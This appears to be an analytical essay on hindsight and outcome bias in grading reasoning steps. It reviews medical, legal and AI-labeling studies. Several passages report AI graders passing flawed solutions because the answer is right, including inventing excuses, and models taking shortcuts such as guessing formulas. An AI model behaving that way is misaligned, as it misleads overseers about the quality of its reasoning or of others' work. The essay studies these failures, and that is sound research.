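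Reviewers scored the care of a patient with a swollen leg as good if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died. For a patient with a headache, they scored the care as adequate after a recovery and poor after a death. The outcome made no clear difference to the scores for a patient with chest pain. It influenced senior doctors as much as junior ones. Reviewers also disagreed widely about what good care looks like, and the scores for every case ranged from one end of the scale to the other.

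Banham-Hall and Stevens call their result hindsight bias, but their reviewers rated quality and gave no probabilities. Reviewers may have thought the death more foreseeable than it was, or they may have marked the doctor down because of the death itself, which would be outcome bias. Plaum and colleagues measured both. As well as rating the care, their Dutch physicians estimated how likely a bad outcome had been:

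| Case | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 20.0% | 14.9% | 32.4% |
| Trauma | 31.5% | 32.1% | 43.5% |
| Chest pain | 38.2% | 49.2% | 62.2% |
| Headache | 7.4% | 6.6% | 8.0% |

In the abdominal pain case, learning of the bad outcome more than doubled its estimated likelihood. In the headache case, neither the estimates nor the ratings of care differed significantly. Since the two measures mostly changed together, hindsight may explain part of the harsher ratings, but the study can't show how much. A physician's general impression that something had gone wrong could also produce both the higher estimates and the harsher ratings.

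Looking for faults in someone's reasoning resembles step grading. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues asked 37 physicians to read eight diagnostic workups and identify any cognitive biases, such as settling on a diagnosis too early. The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases when the ending implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied a wrong one, although the workups were the same.

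A wrong diagnosis led the physicians to report more biases, but they hardly agreed on which ones were present. Their agreement on individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Norman had already raised this problem with research on medical error. Reviewers found cognitive biases in about 68% of one set of cases where errors had occurred. But nobody knows how often the same scrutiny would find them in correctly diagnosed cases, where, Norman remarks, people would call them heuristics instead. Reviewing only failures can't show that a pattern of reasoning causes failure.

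### A flood in Duluth

Courts face a similar problem when they judge whether someone took enough care. Under a common test in American negligence law, failing to take a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident, and *L* is the loss the accident would cause. *P* has to be the probability a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand.

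In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) turned this test into an experiment with 76 Stanford students. In the scenario, the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay an operator to watch it through the winter, when debris might catch under it and cause a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1,000,000, so hiring the operator made sense if the yearly probability of a preventable flood was above 10%. The evidence left room for disagreement, because the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but never as high as the new bridge.

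One group heard the evidence presented as a planning meeting, and only 6 of 25 students (24%) wanted to hire the operator. The others heard nearly the same evidence presented as a trial, after the city had gone without an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Of these 51 students, 29 (57%) held the city liable for a decision that three quarters of the first group would have made. The judge had told them to use only the information available when the city decided. The judge also warned roughly half of them about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have gone differently, but they were about as likely to find the city liable as those who got no warning (56% against 58%).

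Students at the trial also gave higher probabilities for a flood. This fits hindsight bias, but the verdicts may also explain it. Students who favored the operator or held the city liable gave an average estimate of about 16% at the meeting and 18% at the trial. The rest averaged about 7% in both settings. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that students may have decided on liability first and then chosen a number on the matching side of 10%. If so, the flood could have influenced the verdict directly, and the verdict would have led to the higher estimates. A trial also invites people to assign blame in a way that a planning meeting doesn't.

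### Looking for the first error in a failed solution

None of these experiments used written mathematical solutions, so applying their results to step labels is an inference. The study in which physicians searched workups for biases is the closest match. A grader who knows a solution failed has a good reason to look for errors, since a wrong answer means at least one step is bad. But the answer alone doesn't show which one, and the grader may fault a step that would have looked acceptable in a successful solution.

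Such false alarms matter a great deal when graders mark only the first error, because they stop there and never reach the real one. Suppose the real mistake is in step 10, and a grader wrongly faults 2% of sound steps. The chance of stopping too early is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. If knowing that the solution failed doubled the false-alarm rate to 4%, the chance would be 31%. This doubling is based on the physicians, who reported roughly twice as many biases when the diagnosis was wrong. The true increase could be much smaller for graders, because it is usually easier to judge whether a line of algebra is valid than whether a physician settled on a diagnosis too early.

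Hindsight could also make graders place the error too late in the reasoning. Fischhoff suggests that people who know an ending may reason backward from it, and compares this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where one could have gone wrong. A grader who works back from the wrong answer will first reach the mistake nearest the end. Roese and Vohs note that people often settle on the first plausible cause they find, so if that mistake seems to explain the answer, the grader may stop looking and leave an earlier error unmarked.

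Hindsight can affect labels more under a rule like PRM800K's, where graders judge whether a step makes progress. For example, a solver might begin with a valid substitution that leads to long algebra, then drop a minus sign ten lines later. A grader who knows the answer is wrong may blame the substitution, although a more careful solver would have reached the correct answer from there.

Hindsight bias can also affect how annotators apply rules about missing justifications. The ProcessBench annotators had to decide whether a gap in an argument affected the solution's validity. A gap that seems harmless when the final answer is right may look like the obvious cause of failure when the answer is wrong.

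## When is a result good evidence about the reasoning behind it?

A grader who excuses a gap in an argument because the final answer is right may be biased, or may be drawing a sensible conclusion. Good reasoning leads to right answers more often than bad reasoning does, so a right answer is some evidence of good reasoning. Whether it should change a grader's mind depends on what the grader already knows and how reliably they can check the steps.

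### Who has which information

Baron and Hershey divide information about the possible outcomes of a decision into three classes. Only the decision maker has *Actor Information*, only the person judging the decision has *Judge Information*, and both have *Joint Information*. In the heart operation case, the 8% risk of death is Joint Information. The man's death is Judge Information, because the physician couldn't have known about it when deciding.

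The death can't have made the decision worse, but a judge may learn something from it about Actor Information. If the judge doesn't know what risk the physician saw, the death makes it more likely that the risk was high and that the physician ignored a warning. A judge who knows only the outcome can reasonably at first suspect that a bad outcome came from a bad decision. Baron and Hershey give space-shuttle accidents as an example, and note that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Outcomes are most useful when the decision maker knew far more than the judge does, especially if they have a motive to mislead the judge.

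Baron and Hershey removed Actor Information from their own experiments by giving raters all the relevant facts. Studies without this control are harder to interpret. In one they discuss (Mitchell and Kalb, 1981), nurses read about mistakes such as leaving a bed rail down, and knowing the outcome changed their estimates of how likely that outcome had been. This may be hindsight bias, but nurses who read that the patient fell out of bed could also infer that the patient had been sleeping fitfully, which the nurse on duty might have known.

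### The dispute over judging by outcomes

Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, returned to the question of when it is justified to judge a decision by its outcome. According to Lipshitz (1995), whose reply has the same main title, they argued that research had failed to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz objected that this criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy "if A then B; B; therefore A". The inference at issue is presumably that because good decisions usually turn out well, a decision that turned out well was probably good.

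A good outcome makes it more likely than before that the decision was good, but it doesn't by itself show that the decision was probably good. If bad decisions are common and often turn out well, a decision with a good outcome may still be more likely bad than good. Lipshitz argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first settling whether doing so is a bias.

The philosopher Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, defends the use of outcomes more broadly, for two reasons. One is that outsiders rarely have all the evidence, which is also the point about Actor Information. A longtime railroad employee knows things about a stretch of track that no briefing can convey to a juror, so a derailment is some evidence about what the employee knew.

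Hedden's other reason applies even to someone who has all the evidence, because that person may be unsure what it supports. Suppose you have the data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember how to write one step of the statistical formula. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer and the other gives 0.1%, and you think the two versions are equally likely to be correct. If you then learn that an exposed person got the cancer, you should be 99.9% confident that the first version is correct, and therefore that your data supported expecting the cancer.

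Hedden extends this argument to guesses about what other people believed, since beliefs usually follow the evidence to some extent. The students in Fischhoff's last experiment who guessed how others had answered could therefore have had some reason to guess higher after reading an ending, though it is hard to say how much higher. Hedden accepts that people can overreact to an outcome or react to something irrelevant, such as a wish to protect their self-esteem.

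*Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, a 2024 reply to Hedden, argues that psychologists often already design their studies around both points, so there is still ample evidence for the two biases. Baron and Hershey's roulette experiment supports this reply, because its raters had no hidden facts to infer and no difficult evidence to interpret.

Lawyers have a similar disagreement about what juries should hear. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that a bad outcome can be evidence of bad decision-making, and proposes a framework for deciding whether to admit it and how much weight to give it. On this view, a court has to weigh what jurors could learn from the outcome against the risk that it will sway them too much.

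### What can a checker learn from the answer?

Actor Information rarely applies to a written solution, since the grader can read the problem and all the steps. The main exception is when the solver leaves out work. If the solver skips a difficult step and still gets the right answer, they may have known how to do that step, or they may have remembered the answer.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's attempt at a physics problem about the shape of a hanging elastic rope. The model got stuck on the forces, recalled that the shape was a parabola, and added a two-line justification. Its answer was right, but it never produced the derivation the problem was designed to test.

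Hedden's second reason matters more for the written steps. If a fallible checker finds a step suspicious, a right answer makes it somewhat more likely that the step was valid and the checker misread it. A checker who could establish with certainty whether each step follows would learn nothing more about validity from the answer.

Even someone who checks reasoning perfectly can have reason to look at the result if they don't know that their checking is perfect. Hedden borrows a case from the philosopher David Christensen in which someone writes a flawless proof and then learns that their coffee contained a drug that causes 99% of people to make subtle logical mistakes without noticing. Although the proof is still flawless, they would be unreasonable to feel certain of it and could sensibly want to see the reference answer.

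A wrong answer is stronger evidence than a right one because, if the reference answer is correct, it proves that at least one step is bad, whereas a right answer doesn't prove that every step is good. Zheng and colleagues relied on this when they built ProcessBench. They discarded solutions that had a wrong final answer but in which annotators found no error, which were fewer than 1% of the total.

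Reference answers can also be wrong. The experts who labeled solutions for Ren and colleagues found that about 3% of the sampled problems had a wrong reference answer or conditions that were impossible to satisfy.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose 70% of solutions are sound, meaning that every step is valid, and 30% are flawed. Sound solutions receive a "right" mark 95% of the time. The other 5% allows for bad reference answers and for marking programs that misread a correct answer. Flawed solutions reach the right answer 20% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a solution with a right answer is sound:

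```
P(sound | right) = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20)
                 = 0.665 / 0.725
                 ≈ 0.92
```

A right answer raises the probability of soundness from 70% to about 92%.

We now add a reader who flags 60% of flawed solutions and 10% of sound ones. For simplicity, we assume that, within each group, the flags don't depend on whether the answer is right. Before the reader sees the answer, a flagged solution has a 28% chance of being sound (0.07 out of 0.25). The table shows the results for 10,000 solutions once the reader knows the answers.

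| Reader's flag | Final answer | Sound solutions | Flawed solutions | Probability of soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Right | 665 | 360 | 65% |
| Flagged | Wrong | 35 | 1,440 | 2% |
| Not flagged | Right | 5,985 | 240 | 96% |
| Not flagged | Wrong | 315 | 960 | 25% |

A right answer raises the probability that a flagged solution is sound from 28% to 65%. A rational reader who has to choose between "sound" and "flawed" therefore switches to "sound". This reader has weighed the answer correctly, without bias.

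### What happens to the labels?

In every row of the table, the more probable label is the one that matches the answer, so the reader calls every solution with a right answer sound and all the others flawed. A program could have produced the same labels by comparing each answer with the reference, without reading the steps.

Seeing the answers makes the reader withdraw the labels that developers most need. Of the 10,000 solutions, 600 have a right answer but flawed reasoning. The reader flags 360 of these at first, then withdraws all 360 flags after seeing the answers.

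Showing the reader the answer still makes the labels more accurate on average. The reader labels 81% of the solutions correctly without the answer and 90.5% with it. Showing the answer is therefore the better choice for someone who wants as few wrong labels as possible and has no other check. But a developer who has a reference answer can already check final answers. Step labels are useful to that developer where they differ from the result of the answer check, and in this example they never differ once the reader has seen the answer.

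The outcome also counts twice if the developer later adds a separate reward for right answers. In the example, a right answer multiplies the odds that a solution is sound by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, which raises the probability that a flagged solution is sound from 28% to 65%. A developer who mistakes the 65% for a judgment based only on the steps, and applies the same factor again, gets 90%. Training would then strongly reward solutions that have about a one in three chance of being flawed.

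Some of the loss occurs because the reader must choose one of two labels. Among solutions with right answers, a reader who could report probabilities would give flagged ones a 65% chance of being sound and unflagged ones a 96% chance, which would preserve the warning. A more reliable reader would also keep more flags. If the reader still caught 60% of flawed solutions but flagged fewer than about 5.4% of sound ones, a flagged solution with a right answer would still be more likely flawed than sound.

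The result also depends on how often flawed solutions reach the right answer, and 20% may be too low, since the corresponding figure in *GRACE* is 49.5%. Some models replaced the supplied text with memorized knowledge that happened to match the expected answer, and others corrected themselves in a later step. At 49.5%, a flagged solution with a right answer has only a 43% chance of being sound, so a rational reader keeps the flag.

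A right answer is evidence only against errors that would probably have changed it. Most of the errors that Yeadon and colleagues found in the reasoning behind right answers in physics were unlikely to change the answer.

### How often do right answers rest on flawed steps?

ProcessBench contains equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, from twelve models available in 2024. Among the solutions with right answers, the share with at least one bad step rose steadily as the problems got harder. Zheng and colleagues found this pattern for all the models, and no model was much worse than the rest.

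Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for right answers. On 146 competition problems, the models got 117 answers right, and human experts judged the reasoning sound in 58 of those 117. The problems came from the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenMathReasoning, a collection that includes high-school Olympiad problems.

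| Study | Problems | Right answers examined | Share with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 3.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | MATH (competition) | 500 | 18.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 500 | 51.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | OpenMathReasoning | 52 | 42.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | China, preliminary round | 52 | 46.2% |
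| Guo and colleagues | IMO | 13 | 100% |

(The text of *Right Is Not Enough* gives 57.7% as the flawed share for OpenMathReasoning, but the counts show that this is the sound share.)

Guo and colleagues use a stricter definition of a flaw than ProcessBench, which tolerates gaps that don't affect a solution's validity. They require every step to follow logically from the problem and the earlier steps, with no gaps. They also count guessing as a flaw, for example when a model notices a pattern in a few cases and assumes it always holds. Guesses made up 34.1% of the flaws in their full dataset, and logical fallacies made up 59.8%. The IMO figure comes from only 13 solutions, judged by a standard close to that of a full proof.

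The share of right answers found to have flawed reasoning can depend more on how a study defines a flaw than on how hard the problems are. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) used an automated score to assess three small models and classed the reasoning behind 55.4% of their right answers on GSM8K as flawed, compared with 3.5% in ProcessBench. An automated score is weaker evidence than expert labels, and the models differ too, but a gap this large suggests that the two studies were measuring different things.

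The ProcessBench annotators and those working for Guo and colleagues had the reference solutions, and the second group also received the results of an automatic answer check. If knowing that an answer was right made either group more lenient, the true rates are higher than the table shows. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions because the annotators couldn't agree, which could have shifted their figures in either direction.

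Applying the ProcessBench rates to the worked example shows when a rational reader would defer to the answer. If the same invented reader, who is six times as likely to flag a flawed solution as a sound one, flags a solution with a right answer, the chance that the solution is sound is 82% on GSM8K, 42% on MATH, 26% on OlympiadBench and 13% on Omni-MATH. The reader should withdraw the flag only on GSM8K, which has grade-school problems. Real readers would probably make more mistakes on harder problems, so their flags would be less reliable. But the right answer would not help them much, since on Omni-MATH a solution with a right answer has only a 48% chance of being sound before anyone reads the steps.

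Newer models still take many shortcuts on hard problems. Ren and colleagues looked for solutions in which a model guessed a formula or searched numerically for the answer, skipping the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Their AI judges, which didn't see the reference answers, found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition-level problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions. These rates are probably too low, because the judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had confirmed.

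A shortcut can use only valid steps. For example, one model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product, so it estimated their size and tested nearby numbers until the product matched. A step grader could correctly accept every step of such a search.

A right answer is stronger evidence against shortcuts for some models than for others. On the competition and expert-level problems, the judges flagged 14.1% of all solutions from Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 8.2% of those with right answers, so a right answer was some evidence of proper reasoning. The figures were 20.9% and 21.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 22.0% and 21.0% for GPT-5.5. A grader who suspected either model of taking a shortcut would have almost no reason to reconsider on learning that the answer was right.

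## Do graders pass bad steps when the final answer is right?

A right answer can sway annotators only if they know it is right, and in the best-known labeling projects the developers told them.

### What human annotators see

| Project | What annotators saw besides the solution | Which solutions they labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Reference answer and a worked solution | For training, problems the model usually got wrong; for testing, only solutions with right answers |
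| Lightman and colleagues (PRM800K) | Reference answer | Mostly convincing solutions with wrong answers |
| Zheng and colleagues (ProcessBench) | Reference answer and a worked solution | Equal numbers with right and wrong answers |

None of these projects used answer-blind grading. The PRM800K screen showed the reference answer right after the problem, so labelers could read it before the first step. Some newer projects also show the reference answer. The annotation screen for *GRACE* highlights it while annotators decide whether each step is faithful to the supplied text. For *OMIBench* (2026), a test set of Olympiad problems with several images, annotators saw the answer, and the official solution if there was one, while correcting model-written solutions.

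As in PRM800K, the mix of solutions can also lead annotators to expect an error. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), annotators received 300 solutions for each of four tasks. In each set, 255 solutions had wrong answers, because the researchers wanted to collect as many mistakes as possible on a limited budget. An annotator who noticed the mix could expect a mistake in at least 85% of the solutions without seeing any reference answers.

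By contrast, all the test solutions in the study by Uesato and colleagues had right final answers. If that made the annotators lenient, the study's estimates of how often such solutions contained a reasoning mistake are too low.

Annotators also agreed less about these solutions. On the training data, two annotators chose the same first mistake, or agreed that there was none, 92% of the time. On the test solutions they only had to say whether there was any mistake, and they agreed 87% of the time. But they passed most of the test solutions, so chance would have produced about 80% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.34 on the test solutions and 0.915 on the training data. The training figure is slightly inflated because the team had already removed annotators who often disagreed on those solutions. Uesato and colleagues suggest that mistakes behind right answers are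 subtler than those behind wrong answers, which are often fairly clear-cut. Agreement could also fall if a right answer makes some annotators more lenient than others.

The annotators didn't pass every bad step in solutions with correct answers. In one problem, a boat takes on two liters of water for every ten feet it travels. The model wrote 0.2 liters for every ten feet and later calculated a total of 1.6 liters, but then gave the correct answer, 16. An annotator marked the 0.2-liter line as the first mistake.

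ProcessBench has a different weakness. Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions with wrong answers if annotators found no error in them, but they had no such check for solutions with right answers. If annotators missed the errors in one of these, it stayed in the dataset labeled as sound, which makes solutions with right answers look better reasoned than they are.

Some labeling rules take the final answer into account. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) describes one for training data graded by GPT-4o. A step rated "good" always counts as correct. A step rated "neutral" counts as correct only if the final answer is right, so two identical neutral steps can get opposite labels.

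Human annotators commonly see the reference answer when they label reasoning steps. A limited search found no experiment that randomly assigned annotators to see or not see it, so how much it changes their labels is unknown. The closest evidence comes from a study whose graders had no reference answer but could often work it out.

### Planted flaws behind right answers

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a dataset of 1,001 solutions with right answers and deliberately flawed reasoning. They call it Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning. They started from math problems with correct solutions, taken from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench, and introduced one of four flaws:

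| Flaw | How the team made it | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premises | Removed a fact from the problem but left the solution relying on it | 258 |
| Shuffled reasoning | Put the steps in random order | 259 |
| Missing reasoning | Deleted a necessary step | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | Had a language model replace the working with confident assertions of the answer | 256 |

In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. In the altered solution, 60 − 20 = 40 miles remain after the first stop, "so" Henry traveled 25 miles between the stops. The answer is right, but the step 40 − 15 = 25 is missing.

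Two control sets show how well graders do when the reasoning and the answer are both right or both wrong. One contains 861 problems with their original, sound solutions. The other pairs the same problems with solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer are wrong, written by the model Gemini 3 Flash and checked by hand. Graders scored each solution from 0 (completely incorrect) to 3 (entirely correct). A grade counted as accurate if a sound solution got a 3 or a flawed one got anything lower, even a 2.

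Sun and colleagues gave the task to nine AI models trained to reason at length and to 195 adults in the United States, recruited online, who had finished secondary school. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions, earning a ten-cent bonus for each correct response. People and models received the same instructions and examples.

| Task | People | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 80.8% | 94.7% or more |
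| Grading sound reasoning with a right answer | 83.1% | 90.5% to 96.6% |
| Grading flawed reasoning with a wrong answer | 80.3% | 97.4% to 99.9% |
| Grading flawed reasoning with a right answer | 74.5% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

People passed 25.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers and 19.7% of those with wrong answers. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it may come only from solutions with a deleted step, on which people's accuracy was close to chance. If that means about 50%, and the four kinds of flaw were equally common in the sample, people would have averaged about 83% on the other three kinds, slightly better than the 80.3% they scored on flawed solutions with wrong answers.

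The models' results varied much more. OpenAI's o1, the weakest, gave full marks to 74.8% of the flawed solutions with right answers, and GPT-5 did so for 48.4%. No model gave full marks to more than 2.6% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. Newer models generally did better, and the best two, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 83.4% and 78.9%, higher than people. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because people graded only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones from MATH and did worse on them.

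Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the models' errors, since the models wrote more when grading the flawed solutions with right answers than when solving the problems. People, as one would expect, spent less time grading than solving.

### What the models wrote while grading

To see where the grading went wrong, Sun and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify the reasoning each grader wrote before giving a mark. On a substantial share of the flawed solutions, the grader first solved the problem itself and then compared answers. Withholding the reference answer made little difference in those cases because the grader produced its own.

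They named two ways of passing a flawed solution. In *blind endorsement*, the grader misses the flaw and marks the steps correct. In *forced rationalization*, it mentions something odd and then invents a reason to accept it. For example, when grading the problem about Henry's bike trip, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the solution never mentions the 15 miles, concluded that the student must have "internally used" the figure, and awarded full marks.

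Forced rationalization matches outcome bias more closely than blind endorsement does, because the grader notices the problem and excuses it. Outcome bias could also cause blind endorsement, but a grader can overlook a flaw for reasons unrelated to the answer.

It isn't always obvious that an excuse is forced. In another problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution contains a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and other invented laws, followed by the unsupported answer of 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it a 3, dismissing the laws as unnecessary and crediting the solution with the equation *t* + 2*t* = 60, which doesn't appear in it. Haiku classified this as forced rationalization. But the solution does include a sentence noting that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles. That sentence checks the answer without deriving it, and a generous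 teacher might give it some credit.

The classifier's instructions also said that the solution contained a deliberate flaw and ended in the correct answer, which may have biased it toward reading ordinary remarks as excuses. Sun and colleagues compared its classifications with their own on 100 examples and found 75% agreement on how the grader treated the flaw. For the closed models, the classifier had only summaries of the reasoning. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the written reasoning may leave out whatever actually determined the grade.

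### Process reward models

A PRM learns to judge steps one at a time, so a right final answer might be expected not to sway its scores. Sun and colleagues tested three PRMs and Jev, a model that grades whole solutions. For the two PRMs that give each step a numerical score, they counted a solution as flawed if any step scored below 0.5.

The 7-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang and colleagues correctly judged 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers and 79.3% of the sound ones, but only 67.8% of the flawed solutions with right answers. The other three scored lower on that last set, as low as 41.6%. All four caught most of the circular solutions (74% to 91%) but fewer than half of those with a deleted step (18% to 49%).

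Sun and colleagues say these failures closely mirror the answer bias they found in the other models. But at least part of the difference between the two sets must come from the flaws themselves. On flawed solutions with wrong answers, the lowest step score so far fell below 0.5, on average, before the middle of the solution. These PRMs score each step using only the text up to that point, so a wrong answer on the last line can't have caused the earlier drop.

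This fits one of the team's explanations, that a PRM gives too little weight to earlier lines. Each line in a shuffled solution, or one with a gap, may be true on its own, so such a PRM will pass it. The team also suspects that rollout labels contribute, because a strong completer can repair a gap and still reach the right answer.

### Would a reasonable grader fault these solutions?

The flawed solutions with wrong answers contain ordinary errors such as bad arithmetic, the wrong formula or a misread problem. None of the four planted flaws is an error of this kind. A model that catches 18,000 − 3,000 = 12,000 but passes a shuffled solution may be better at finding false statements than at noticing disorder, whether or not the final answer is right.

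Sun and colleagues ruled out one simpler difference, writing style. They had Gemini write 240 new wrong solutions in the style of the originals, and five models still caught between 88.75% and 99.58% of them. But these solutions contained ordinary errors, so the check doesn't separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the flaw.

Whether a deleted step is an error depends on the grading standard. ProcessBench's rule allows harmless gaps, and most readers can supply the missing 40 − 15 in the solution about Henry's bike trip, so an annotator following that rule could pass it. The instructions for this study list "logical leaps" among the significant errors, but none of the six worked examples shows a deleted step. People and models both did poorly on this flaw, perhaps partly because they were unsure of the rule.

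The instructions are clearer about order. One of the examples is a shuffled solution with a right answer, scored 1 out of 3. GPT-5.4 still gave full marks to a shuffled solution, commenting that the order was "not ideal" but that there was no real logical flaw. A grader who had read the example should have deducted points, though many teachers would agree with GPT-5.4's comment.

It is harder to see how a right answer could have misled graders when the problem was missing a premise. Without a necessary fact, a grader can't solve the problem to confirm that the solution's answer is right. The grader might remember the original problem, but might also simply accept the number the solution supplies. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) found that models often accept unsupported facts they can use. Four models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to say that a question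 couldn't be answered when it included an invented price than when it included an equally unsupported but useless fact, such as someone's birthplace. However, the models were answering questions, not grading, and it can be reasonable to use a premise the questioner supplies.

Madiraju also tested omitted steps directly. Four models judged whether the answer followed in worked solutions to grade-school problems. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a necessary step, and some contained an invented fact.

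| Judge | Rejected intact solutions | Rejected solutions with a deleted step | Rejected solutions with an invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. Qwen2.5-3B's results mean little, since it approved nearly everything. Gemma-4-26B's results are more informative because it rejected solutions with invented facts far more often than those with deleted steps.

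Madiraju considers it defensible to pass a solution with a deleted step if the remaining steps imply it, because the judges were asked only whether the answer followed. The experiment therefore measures how little judges react to gaps, but doesn't show that they accept invalid reasoning. It also has no matching solutions with wrong answers, so it can't show whether a right answer made the judges more tolerant. It does show that models can pass solutions with deleted steps at very high rates when the question makes passing them reasonable, which weakens the case for attributing every such missed gap to the right answer.

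Sun and colleagues have further evidence from models whose internal workings they could inspect. They gave these models a shorter instruction to reject any solution with logical gaps, invalid steps or invented premises, even if the answer was right, but didn't mention the order of steps. They also trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity, to tell sound solutions from flawed ones.

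| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B's verdicts | Probe on GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-235B's verdicts | Probe on Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Missing premises | 68.2% | 66.4% | 73.2% | 78.0% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 56.9% | 37.5% | 70.0% |

(The figures are the shares judged correctly.)

The gap is largest for shuffled reasoning. GPT-oss-20B passed 77% of the shuffled solutions, yet the probe classified 84% of them correctly from the model's internal activity. Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer leads the model to pass solutions despite moderate flaws it has detected. The model could equally have detected the disorder but not counted it as an error, since this instruction never said to. That explanation doesn't fit deleted steps, which the instruction clearly covers, and GPT-oss-20B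 still passed 59% of the solutions with a deleted step.

These models caught circular reasoning, the hardest of the four flaws to defend, most reliably, even though the final answers were right. Graders can evidently still notice some flaws when the answer is right. However, none of the four flaws is a plain false statement like "fifteen twelves make 170" in the cinema example. This dataset therefore can't be used to measure how often graders pass false statements when the final answer is right, which matters more for most step labels.

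### Changing only the answer

To isolate the effect of the answer, a study has to keep the flaw the same. Mancoridis and Hitzig come a little closer to this in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026). They had ten models write flawed explanations for right and wrong answers, then asked each model whether its own explanations fit that description. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.58 when the answer was meant to be right and 0.79 when it was meant to be wrong. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. Low agreement could also mean that the model failed to write what the researchers asked for, and bad reasoning that ends in the right answer is probably harder to write.

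Sun and colleagues ran a stricter test on flawed solutions that a model had wrongly passed. They added one to the final answer, so that 9 hours became 10, and left the reasoning unchanged. They made this change in three ways. In the simplest, they put the new answer in the text. In the other two, they kept the right answer in the text but replaced the model's internal activity at that point with the activity that the wrong answer produced. They did this either in every layer or only in the layer where a probe could best tell sound solutions from flawed ones. The table shows how often the verdict changed from correct to incorrect.

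| Model | New answer in the text | Activity replaced in all layers | Activity replaced in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

Only the answer changed, so it must have influenced these verdicts. The rates look higher than they would for flawed solutions in general, because the test began with solutions the model had already passed. In a separate breakdown by flaw, for example, GPT-oss-20B changed its verdict on 52.5% of the shuffled solutions it had passed. It had passed 77% of all shuffled solutions, so the answer changed its verdict on roughly 40% of the total.

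Because the solutions had all been wrongly passed to begin with, the verdicts could also change only from "correct" to "incorrect". Any change to the text that made a model less likely to say "correct" would have counted as an effect of the answer. Changing an irrelevant number by one would show how much of the effect comes from making any change at all.

A larger difficulty is that the altered solutions really are wrong, so a model that rejects one may have found only the new error. In one example, GPT-oss-20B had passed a circular solution to an algebra problem whose answer began with 21*a*⁵. With the answer changed to 22*a*⁵, it rejected the solution and explained that the coefficient was wrong, but still didn't mention the circular reasoning. After the change, the graders' written reasoning contained far fewer endorsements and rationalizations and many more rejections, but a grader can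 reject a solution for its last line without being any better at detecting errors in the earlier steps.

The breakdown by flaw is hard to interpret for the same reason. Verdicts changed at similar rates for every flaw, between 40.0% and 66.7%, with no statistically significant differences. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the right answer is causally necessary for the failures whatever the flaw. But we would also expect similar rates if the models were only checking the answer, because a wrong answer is equally easy to spot whichever flaw comes before it.

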